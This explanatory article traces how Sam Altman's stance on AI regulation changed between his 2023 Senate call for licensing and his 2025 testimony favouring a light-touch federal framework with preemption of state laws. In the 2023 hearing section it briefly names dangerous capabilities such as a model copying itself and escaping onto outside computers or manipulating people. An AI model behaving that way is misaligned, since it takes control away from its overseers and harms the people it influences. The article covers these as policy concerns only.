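# Sam Altman's 2025 Senate testimony and his move away from licensing AI

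## The 2023 proposal to license powerful AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee a federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems. On May 8, 2025, he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed prior approval process would be "disastrous", and he favoured a single light-touch federal framework instead.

Fortune (2025) described Altman's second Senate appearance as "worlds away" from his first, which is truer of the tone than of the substance. The 2023 proposal was narrower than it sounded, and both Altman and OpenAI had begun to qualify it well before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

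Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. The San Francisco company builds large AI models and sells access to them. It released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In his written statement for the 2023 hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described a company controlled by a nonprofit, with billions of dollars from Microsoft and a legal cap on what investors and employees could earn. He told the senators that he held no equity in OpenAI.

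The debate over regulating such companies uses four terms that are easy to confuse. Licensing means that a developer needs a government permit, which the government can withdraw, to build or release AI above a set capability. Prior approval means that the government must clear a model before its release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears new drugs. Licensing is one way to impose prior approval. Standards are agreed tests and methods of measurement. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops many of them, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. For AI it would take an act of Congress, and OpenAI asked for it in March 2025.

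### The hearing of May 16, 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of current AI methods. Several senators said Congress had acted too late on social media and should not do so again. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

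In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing requirements. He was firmer later, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Second, he proposed a set of safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he proposed independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model met the stated thresholds.

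### How the licence would have worked

Altman never described the whole scheme in one place, but his answers to other senators supply many of the details. The licence would cover the developer's effort, while the tests would apply to each model. The scheme therefore included prior approval as well as licensing, because a licensed company would still have had to get each new model through the tests. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, and asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied. When Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about a six-month pause in AI development, Altman opposed it and spoke instead of safety standards that a model should pass before training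 starts.

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define the threshold above which a model would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, open-source projects and individual researchers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Peter Welch of Vermont that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

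Altman narrowed the proposal further in his answer to Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast. He said he meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, rather than for what models could do at the time. He was unsure how far off that was. On that reading, GPT-4 needed no licence. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Ossoff, because he had already told Hawley that existing models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, and a strict persuasion threshold might have applied to OpenAI's own product immediately.

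Altman's written testimony was softer than his spoken testimony. It recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a crucial threshold, together with incentives to comply. Registration is the weaker requirement because a developer only has to notify the government of a model, whereas a licence requires permission that the government can refuse. He also asked for flexible standards, updated regularly by a broad range of experts, and for international cooperation on licensing. His three recommendations did not include a new federal agency. The strongest form of the 2023 position therefore rests on what he said aloud, partly in reply to leading questions from senators who already liked the idea.

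Altman sounded more cautious again five weeks later. Kennedy had asked in writing which factors Congress should weigh when drafting AI laws. In his reply of June 22, Altman began by pointing out that many existing laws already applied to AI, and he said he looked forward to "a balanced approach" (Altman, 2023, *Questions for the Record*).

### Objections in the room

Hawley doubted that an agency would stay independent, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed instead that Congress create a federal right to sue, so that anyone harmed by generative AI could bring evidence to court. Altman responded only to the idea of a right to sue, asking whether people couldn't already sue and agreeing that clearer laws on the technology and on consumer protection would be good. Marcus argued against relying on the courts because litigation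 can take a decade or more and existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

Both men had a point, depending on the kind of harm. Marcus told the senators about a law professor whom a chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. A lawsuit can compensate that professor, but it is a poor remedy for a new pathogen because it would come too late. Altman's proposal was aimed mostly at dangers like the pathogen.

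IBM rejected the agency for different reasons. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and enforced by existing regulators. She worried that waiting for a new body would delay action on present harms. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono thought rules based on use would be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware added that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

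Marcus wanted something closer to drug approval. Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a company would have to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Because Marcus worried about the scale of deployment, his review could have applied to products like ChatGPT straight away, whereas Altman's licence would have covered only more capable models. Kennedy called the idea of a review before release "a good one", though he was not sure he agreed with it.

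Blumenthal, though sympathetic, warned that a new agency without money and scientific expertise would be useless, because the companies "will run circles around them".

Another objection was that licences protect the companies that already lead. Marcus said in the hearing that rules can be so burdensome that only big firms can comply and small ones drop out. Altman had just named the same danger, and the threshold was his answer to it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was much harsher in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), accusing the company of wanting the government to help it "corner a market". Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) still mentions the criticism, about both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

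The threshold only partly answers the charge that licensing would protect the leading firms from competitors. It would have exempted a small firm only while the firm stayed small or behind, so a challenger catching up with the leaders would have needed a licence just as it began to compete with them. The leaders would also have helped shape the rules. At the hearing Altman offered to send Kennedy a list of dangerous capabilities to test for and the names of people qualified to run the regime. None of this proves that he wanted protection from competitors. Marcus, who was not an ally of Altman's, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the risks was plain to anyone sitting next to him.

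### Signs of change before 2025

OpenAI objected to one form of prior approval in the EU before Altman called for licensing, so its lobbying in Brussels does not show a change of mind after the hearing. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on June 20, 2023, first reported the lobbying, using documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. In the main document, a seven-page white paper from September 2022, eight months before Altman testified, the company argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself "high-risk", a label in the EU's draft AI Act that brought duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also asked for freedom to update its systems for safety reasons without first going through a possibly long official assessment.

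A spokesperson told TIME that OpenAI had commented at the request of European policymakers and supported the EU's goals. In May 2023, Altman himself told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since OpenAI wanted lighter duties for the products it was selling and Altman wanted licences for models that did not yet exist. Both also suited the company. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, complained to Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, then opposed any proposal to make those measures the legal minimum.

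Altman's language shifted in 2024, though not all in one direction. On February 13, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reported that he had told the Emirati AI minister it was very hard to get regulatory ideas right "in a vacuum". He suggested that the United Arab Emirates could be the place to try out AI technologies and later lead on global rules.

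On May 7, in the Brookings webinar *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), Altman said he agreed with the spirit of thresholds based on computing power but expected small models to become dangerous too. He preferred a framework in which powerful models take safety tests, and those found capable of serious harm fall under "some sort of regime". He had told Ossoff something similar a year earlier. He also imagined countries agreeing on "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms. But he no longer saw a path to getting a law enacted. In September 2026, he told Axios that in 2023 he had thought Congress "was going to do something".

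The same month, Altman made the remark that sounds most like his 2025 testimony. "I'd be super nervous about regulatory overreach here," he said on the *All-In* podcast, according to Business Insider. He said regulators could go wrong by doing even a little too much, or by doing too little. But he still wanted an agency, now an international one, to make sure that the most powerful systems went through reasonable safety testing, and he thought an agency would cope better with fast-moving technology than detailed laws would. He compared the tests to those an aircraft must pass before certification, which is a form of prior approval. Asked about California's bills, he said that most of those he had seen concerned him and that he worried about each state regulating AI on its own.

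One of those bills, SB 1047, became the main test of where OpenAI stood. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to test such models for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut them down. The cost threshold spared small firms, as Altman had wanted in 2023. The bill was milder than his idea in one way, because it required no licence. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, and the state's attorney general would have enforced the law.

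OpenAI (2024) opposed the California bill in a letter of August 21, which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed and Altman did not. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and weaken the country against China. He left the states a smaller role, on issues such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, none of which would have created a licence. One would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, the body within NIST that tested models by voluntary agreement, and the others concerned access to research resources and AI education.

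Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to the bill's provisions on weapons risks because a state would be enforcing them. He also said that OpenAI shared the aim of safe development. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was not new. Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, and Marcus had warned at the same hearing that differing rules in Missouri and California might force companies to train separate models. OpenAI's opposition to mandatory testing before release is harder to reconcile with Altman's 2023 testimony, since the federal alternatives it endorsed included nothing comparable. Two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's stance in a separate letter, which DailyAI's *Whistleblowers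 criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) covered on August 26.

The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and Congress had still not passed the federal law OpenAI said it preferred.

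## Altman, the Trump administration and OpenAI's March 2025 proposals

OpenAI had objected to state AI laws before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. His victory meant that the new administration might act on those objections, and that Altman needed good relations with a man he had once publicly called a threat to national security.

### Altman and Trump

In a 2016 blog post, which Mic's *A Tech Luminary Nails Why You Should Speak Out Against Trump* reprinted in full, Altman granted that Trump was right about some big problems, such as slow economic growth, but called him "irresponsible in the way dictators are". That October, Altman wrote on Twitter that Trump was "unfit to be President", as Kokalitcheva reported in *Silicon Valley Torn Over Investor Peter Thiel’s Support of Donald Trump* (2016). Altman was explaining why Y Combinator would not cut ties with Thiel, who had given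 $1.25 million to Trump's campaign.

Altman publicly reconciled with Trump over the winter of 2024–25. In December, he planned to donate $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund and said he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund*. Meta had announced a gift of the same size a day earlier and Amazon was planning one, so the donation is weak evidence that Altman was especially close to Trump.

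Stargate is better evidence. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would deploy the first $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The Japanese investor SoftBank was responsible for the company's finances and OpenAI for its operations. The announced money was private, but Fortune (2025) reported that Trump would issue executive orders to help the data centres get the large amount of electricity they needed. When Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a close Trump ally, wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", Altman told him he was wrong.

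During that quarrel Altman posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". He did not expect to agree with Trump on everything but thought Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways", as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump* (2025). In a February interview that Windows Central covered, Altman said the Biden administration had been "not friendly to tech or business".

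On May 13, five days after his second Senate appearance, Altman was in Riyadh with Trump and several other technology executives. Trump gave the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 more access to advanced American chips that day, according to *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (Goldman, 2025). Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman she feared that the United States was trading a long-term strategic advantage for short-term deals. On May 15, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The following week, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the city, with G42 among the partners, and thanked Trump for his support in *Introducing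 Stargate UAE*.

The friendship can't fully explain Altman's change of position, because OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 months before the donation, and the Gulf deals became public only after the Senate hearing. Deals that large take time to negotiate, though, so Altman may well have had them in mind when he testified. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI also wanted a lot from the administration that had nothing to do with safety rules, including energy, permits and permission to export chips.

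### A new policy in Washington

Trump quickly rolled back Joe Biden's executive order on AI and issued his own, which called for an AI action plan, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new order, Executive Order 14179 of January 23, made it official policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then invited proposals for the plan by March 15. It asked how to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation, according to NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the consultation. NITRD later published 10,068 responses.

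Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the policy at a summit in Paris in February, where he warned against "excessive regulation". He had another reason to dislike licensing, because he had earlier questioned whether companies such as OpenAI were calling for rules to keep out new competitors, according to Fortune (2024). Altman answered that OpenAI had itself been "the little up-and-comer very recently". Critics had raised the same suspicion about Altman's 2023 proposal.

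In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable and cheap model that anyone could download. Axios (2025) reported that Trump officials had made beating China a major priority while dismantling or reshaping Biden-era safety policy. OpenAI saw R1 as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and as a reason to reduce the burden on American developers. Anthropic (2025), by contrast, focused on the model's safety. Its testers found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm, and the company concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly.

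### The exchange OpenAI proposed

OpenAI sent its 15-page submission on March 13. Chris Lehane, the vice president for global affairs, signed it and Altman did not, though Lehane cited one of Altman's essays in support. In the first of its five parts, headed "Preemption", Lehane (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" between government and industry.

The arrangement would start with a single office under the Commerce Department, a "front door" through which AI companies could reach the government's national security and economic experts. Lehane suggested it might be created by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. Companies of any size could work with the office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that joined would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test their models on secure federal premises. The office would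 compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign ones for back doors, and coordinate technical standards for evaluating and safeguarding frontier models.

In return, the government would give companies classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese espionage. It would also make it easier for them to get federal contracts, including for national security work, and protect any information they shared. Participating companies would get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's only example of such a rule was SB 1047.

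Lehane justified the last item by citing the "781 and counting" AI bills introduced in the states that year. The specific request was narrower than the range of those bills. It covered only rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that took part, while the bills dealt with many subjects, including discrimination by AI systems. But Lehane also asked for a guarantee that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in innovation, which could cover almost anything. He was also counting bills, many of them overlapping, rather than laws in force. In a footnote, he conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The administration could have set up the office and shared intelligence without one, but could not have provided the relief from state law.

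Lehane's main argument for that relief was that state laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The argument has some merit, particularly for models that anyone can download. But a federal licence would also be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against DeepSeek, so the argument, if accepted, counts against almost any binding rule on American developers, state or federal.

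In the other four parts, Lehane asked the government to do more. On exports, he wanted to keep the three tiers of Biden's "diffusion rule", which capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, but to move more countries into the uncapped top tier and organise global bans on Huawei's chips. On copyright, he wanted to preserve developers' freedom to train on protected works under the American doctrine of fair use, and warned that without it "the race for AI is effectively over". On infrastructure, he supported tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees, along with a national programme to build transmission lines and special zones with faster permits. He also wanted federal agencies to buy AI sooner, since security approval took 12 to 18 months compared with one to three in the private sector, and to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

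### One release under both regimes

The table compares how a hypothetical developer would be treated under Altman's proposal and under Lehane's, assuming in each case that Congress has passed the necessary law. The developer has finished a model that can help create a novel biological agent. Altman told senators in 2023 that this was one of the capabilities that might require a licence.

| | Licence, 2023 | Voluntary exchange, 2025 |
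|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release? | The federal agency, if the model fails a required test or the developer loses its licence | Only the developer. The federal office can warn it but not overrule it |
| What must the developer disclose? | Enough for the agency and outside auditors to check the model against the safety thresholds. Altman gave no fuller list | Nothing. A developer that joins shares information by agreement |
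| What if the developer declines to take part? | It may not build or release the model | It may release the model, but loses the intelligence, easier contracts and protection from state rules |

The difference matters most when a model does badly in tests. The licence would block its release until the developer fixed it, whereas under the exchange federal experts would explain the problem and might share classified knowledge that helps to solve it. That knowledge would be useful because few companies know much about real weapons programmes. Most developers would probably listen, if only to keep their federal contracts, but one racing a competitor could release the model anyway. Lehane did not say whether a company that ignored a warning would keep its liability protection, or how much a company would have to share to count as a participant.

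Preemption would also remove a possible state check on developers. If a state had passed a law like SB 1047, its attorney general could sue a developer outside the federal scheme for breaking the safety rules. A developer that had joined would be exempt, even though the scheme required nothing of it. This exemption gave developers little incentive to join in March 2025, because SB 1047 had been vetoed. The incentive would grow only if states passed the kind of law OpenAI objected to.

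If Congress did nothing, the licence would not exist, and the exchange would shrink to voluntary testing with some intelligence and contracts attached. Meyer noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) that most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration such testing. OpenAI was therefore offering the government something it largely had in return for a new exemption.

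### Critics, defenders and rivals

The journalist David Meyer had been blunter on the day of the submission. In *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025), he contrasted the submission with Altman's many earlier appeals for regulation and saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the suggestion that the government give companies a smoother path to contracts as a reward for joining the scheme. He also pointed out that the Trump administration had gutted the AI Safety Institute, the scheme's proposed home, through mass firings. Still, he thought the worry about conflicting state laws was reasonable.

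Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and co-founder of an AI start-up, said in TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* that replacing those laws with a federal framework without safety provisions would leave safety decisions to companies' own technology executives, which he called a "big risk". He was speaking about federal frameworks in general, but his warning fits OpenAI's proposal well because the proposed standards would not have been binding. In the same article, Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argued for a single federal policy, which would spare businesses "50 sets of AI regulations that all look vastly different".

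The lawyer Oliver Roberts favoured preemption, but wrote in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that Congress would struggle to define AI and fight over which state laws to override. He suggested that it override only state rules on how developers train, test and deploy frontier models, and let states govern particular uses, such as AI in job interviews. His proposal is close to the narrow reading of Lehane's request, although he doubted that the line between the two categories would be clear.

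Lehane defended the submission in FOX Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. He called the Trump administration "incredibly accessible" and argued that joining the scheme would let companies test their models and avoid "EU style laws". He said such laws were moving through state governments and would put America at a disadvantage. The "EU style" label fits Colorado's 2024 law on "high risk" AI systems better than it fits rules on frontier model security, the rules he had specifically asked Congress to override.

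Google also asked for preemption, with fewer conditions. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for federal law to override state laws affecting frontier models, without requiring developers to join anything in return. Google supported voluntary government evaluations and proposed that other countries accept the results of tests by a developer's home government. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, and did not want developers held responsible when customers misused their models. In a passage about foreign regulation, it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models, which comes close to rejecting prior approval outright.

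Anthropic's proposals differed from OpenAI's. The online journal Just Security reviewed the submissions and named OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicit supporters of preemption, but not Anthropic. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and tighten chip exports, while OpenAI wanted more countries exempted from caps. Anthropic also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them.

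Anthropic's request was conditional and weaker than Altman's in 2023, because a duty to test a model does not include a duty to withhold one that fails. But Anthropic made it a week before OpenAI's submission, to the same officials and with the same appeals to American dominance. A licensing agency had no chance in the politics of early 2025, but OpenAI could still have asked for mandatory testing.

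## The hearing of May 8, 2025

Altman had not signed OpenAI's March submission, so his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee eight weeks later is a better guide to his own views. The hearing lasted just over three hours and dealt mainly with competition with China, according to the committee's official transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

### The committee and the witnesses

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing and opened by presenting a choice between America's history of "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s, when it regulated lightly and, in 1998, passed a temporary moratorium on internet taxes so that state laws would not break up the market. Cruz objected even to voluntary guidance, which he compared to Orwell, and complained, without naming Altman,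 that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He promised a bill that would prevent "needless state overregulation" and create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

Altman testified with Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator, who runs the computing provider CoreWeave, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All four came from the industry, whereas the 2023 panel had included Marcus, an outside critic. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a new mood in Washington, where safety and civil rights had fallen out of favor and "dissing Europe" had become popular. Altman's testimony fit that mood. He put aside his script to talk about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis, praised Cruz's remarks on innovation, and added, "I do not want to live in Europe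 either."

Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), proposed no regulation. He wrote that AGI would create new risks and would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe," but the only safeguards he described were OpenAI's own testing and transparency. He also wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and wanted more chips, data, energy and supercomputers.

He also wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI while Trump was in office, which meant by January 2029. In 2023 he had told Hirono that he did not know how far off AGI was, and that he wanted the government to license systems approaching it. He no longer mentioned licences, even though he now thought AGI was less than four years away.

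### What Altman called "disastrous"

Cruz first asked the witnesses who was winning the AI race. Altman said he thought America was ahead, though not by "a huge amount of time", and that it needed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz then turned to standards, a term he said was often code for regulations. He argued that state legislatures were copying the EU and gave the example of California's SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that registers cars. He asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

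"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

Cruz misstated the history of SB 1047, which the legislature had passed and Governor Newsom had vetoed. The bill also did not require a licence. Altman did not correct the description. He also did not challenge the joke about registration, although his written testimony in 2023 had recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models.

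In support of his answer, he said that an AI company cannot make the best models if it lacks computing power, algorithms or data. He also said that American influence depends on people around the world choosing American products, as they do with iPhones and Google. The country would therefore fall behind, he argued, if its rules on training data were stricter than other countries', or if it could not build data centres and make chips at home. If rules kept American companies from building the products people want, people would use better foreign ones. He was also nervous about "standards being set too early", though he was happy for the government to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

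Most of this has little to do with prior approval. Training data is largely a copyright question, and data centres depend on permits, power and money. The government could require safety tests for new models without changing the rules on either. The point about products is more relevant, but how much it matters depends on how long approval takes and which models need it, and Altman discussed neither. A two-week test of a few models a year would slow American companies much less than an open-ended review of every update.

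Altman came closer to giving evidence when Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing a great new thing "not available in the EU", because some places have a "long process before a model can go out". He warned that users there could end up months behind even when a product was quite safe. He didn't name a product or a law. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, later blamed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for limiting Europeans' access to the most capable models. If she was right, the delays came from privacy rules and are little evidence of how testing models for dangerous capabilities would affect releases.

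Press reports differed on what Altman had called disastrous. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that he meant proposals "requiring AI developers to vet their systems before rolling them out". Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a very critical commentary, quoted that summary and reasonably asked whether OpenAI planned not to vet its systems. But Cruz had asked about government approval. A company can test its own models without needing permission to release them, and Altman told the same hearing that OpenAI did such testing.

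GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* is more accurate in its text than in its headline. The text applies "disastrous" to requiring government approval for the release of powerful AI, and calls Altman's answer a "striking reversal" of his 2023 recommendation. But it omits two parts of the question he was asked, the words "heavy handed" and the comparison with the EU. Whether Altman contradicted himself depends partly on how much significance those parts should be given.

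### The regulation he would accept

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, immediately responded that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked whether Altman thought self-regulation was sufficient. "No," Altman said. "I think some policy is good." But he said it could easily go too far, and that he had become "more afraid" of that as he learned more about how the world works.

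He added that people want generally safe products, and that passengers boarding an aeroplane do not think about doing the safety testing themselves. The example was odd because he had just rejected prior approval, and passengers can trust an airliner partly because a regulator had to certify the design first. On the *All-In* podcast a year earlier, Altman had used aircraft certification to explain why powerful models should go through safety tests.

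Altman also agreed with other senators on some general points. He had already told Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, that "of course" there needed to be some guardrails, but he didn't say which. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether a risk-based approach was the best way to regulate AI without stifling innovation, he said it made a lot of sense to him. Klobuchar had just mentioned her bill with the Republican John Thune on the riskiest uses of AI. According to IAPP, the version from the previous Congress would have set up a certification regime. But she asked Altman only about the general approach, so his answer didn't show whether he supported certification.

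John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked whether independent evaluations could help validate OpenAI's internal testing if qualified evaluators carried them out to agreed standards and companies took part voluntarily. Altman said that outside testers were a "critical part" of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. In 2023 he had wanted the law to require outside experts to examine models, but he did not repeat that call in his answer. Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations, so Altman did not have to choose between voluntary and compulsory testing.

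Altman was less enthusiastic about NIST. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses to answer yes or no on whether the country needed NIST to set standards. The other three said yes. "I do not think we need it," Altman said. "It can be helpful." He later told Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, that a bad standard can set a technology back, so industry should find the right ones before they are officially adopted. This is sensible for technical protocols, and Smith described the process in much the same way. The argument is weaker for safety thresholds, because the companies that have to meet them would also be choosing them.

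Altman faced his sharpest challenge over privacy. He had told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that privacy would become one of the most important issues in AI because people tell these systems so much about their lives, and he encouraged the senators to take it seriously. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, then confronted him with a recent remark in which, by Markey's account, Altman said the government should not impose privacy regulations on AI but should "respond very quickly as the problems emerge". Markey did not say where the remark came from. Altman had spoken about privacy in April at IAPP's Global Privacy Summit, where he stressed how much attention boards and chief executives were paying to it.

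Markey objected to waiting for problems, because biased algorithms were already affecting mortgages, job applications and medical care. He wanted Congress to pass his AI Civil Rights Act, which would make companies find and remove bias before they deployed an algorithm. Altman had agreed only that algorithms can discriminate and that OpenAI works to prevent it. His response to the bill would have shown where he stood on compulsory vetting by developers, which, according to Lima-Strong's summary, he had called disastrous. But Markey used up his time on the speech, and Altman never got to reply.

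### State laws and a single federal framework

Altman was much clearer about state regulation. Lummis asked how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. "I think it would be quite bad," he said, because he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of regulation. He then asked for "one Federal framework that is light touch" and lets companies move quickly. Lummis asked whether any other witness disagreed about the patchwork, and none did.

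In the final question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on states issuing comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that "one Federal approach focused on light touch" and an even playing field sounded great to him.

Cruz had combined two different policies. Ordinary preemption replaces state rules with a national one, whereas a learning period could block state rules for ten years even if Congress wrote none. Altman endorsed preemption but avoided endorsing a learning period, at least by name. The difference mattered within days, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget proposal. Zvi objected that the ban offered no federal rules in exchange.

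Altman called for a light-touch regulatory framework but did not say what it would contain. When Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked what companies needed from the government to stay ahead of China, Altman listed infrastructure, certainty about training models, a "reasonable, fair, light touch regulatory framework" and the ability to bring in talented researchers. He described the framework's purpose as letting companies deploy products quickly and win in the market, and did not name any risk it should reduce.

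Smith went further than Altman without annoying Cruz. He too had warned against "preapproval requirements including at state levels", but in reply to the final question he said that the federal government should be able to lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". Altman, answering the same question a minute or so earlier, had not included safety reviews among the federal government's tasks. Smith did not say whether companies would have to submit to these reviews or what would happen to a model that did badly, so he may have had something voluntary in mind. A review before release does not have to give the government a veto. Federal experts could examine a model, and even publish their findings, while leaving the decision to the developer.

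### The written answers

Senators also sent Altman written questions, and the Senate Commerce Committee printed his replies with the transcript. Policy staff and lawyers usually review such replies, so they probably reflect OpenAI's position more than Altman's own thinking.

Altman's written answers were more favorable to NIST than his testimony had been. When Cantwell asked again how its standards could help, he said NIST could improve the science of measuring what models can do, give industry a common vocabulary for safety and security, help reconcile different countries' rules on frontier models, and develop technical standards for AI agents. He also pointed out that China had gained influence over 5G by participating actively in the bodies that set its standards. These answers fit the March submission, in which Lehane wanted federal help with standards but no federal power to enforce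 them.

Cantwell also asked whether Altman supported the work of the US AI Safety Institute. Altman called OpenAI's partnership with it "constructive" and "a good model" of cooperation on national security risks. Smith simply answered yes to the same question. The difference is small, but Altman specifically praised the partnership for being voluntary.

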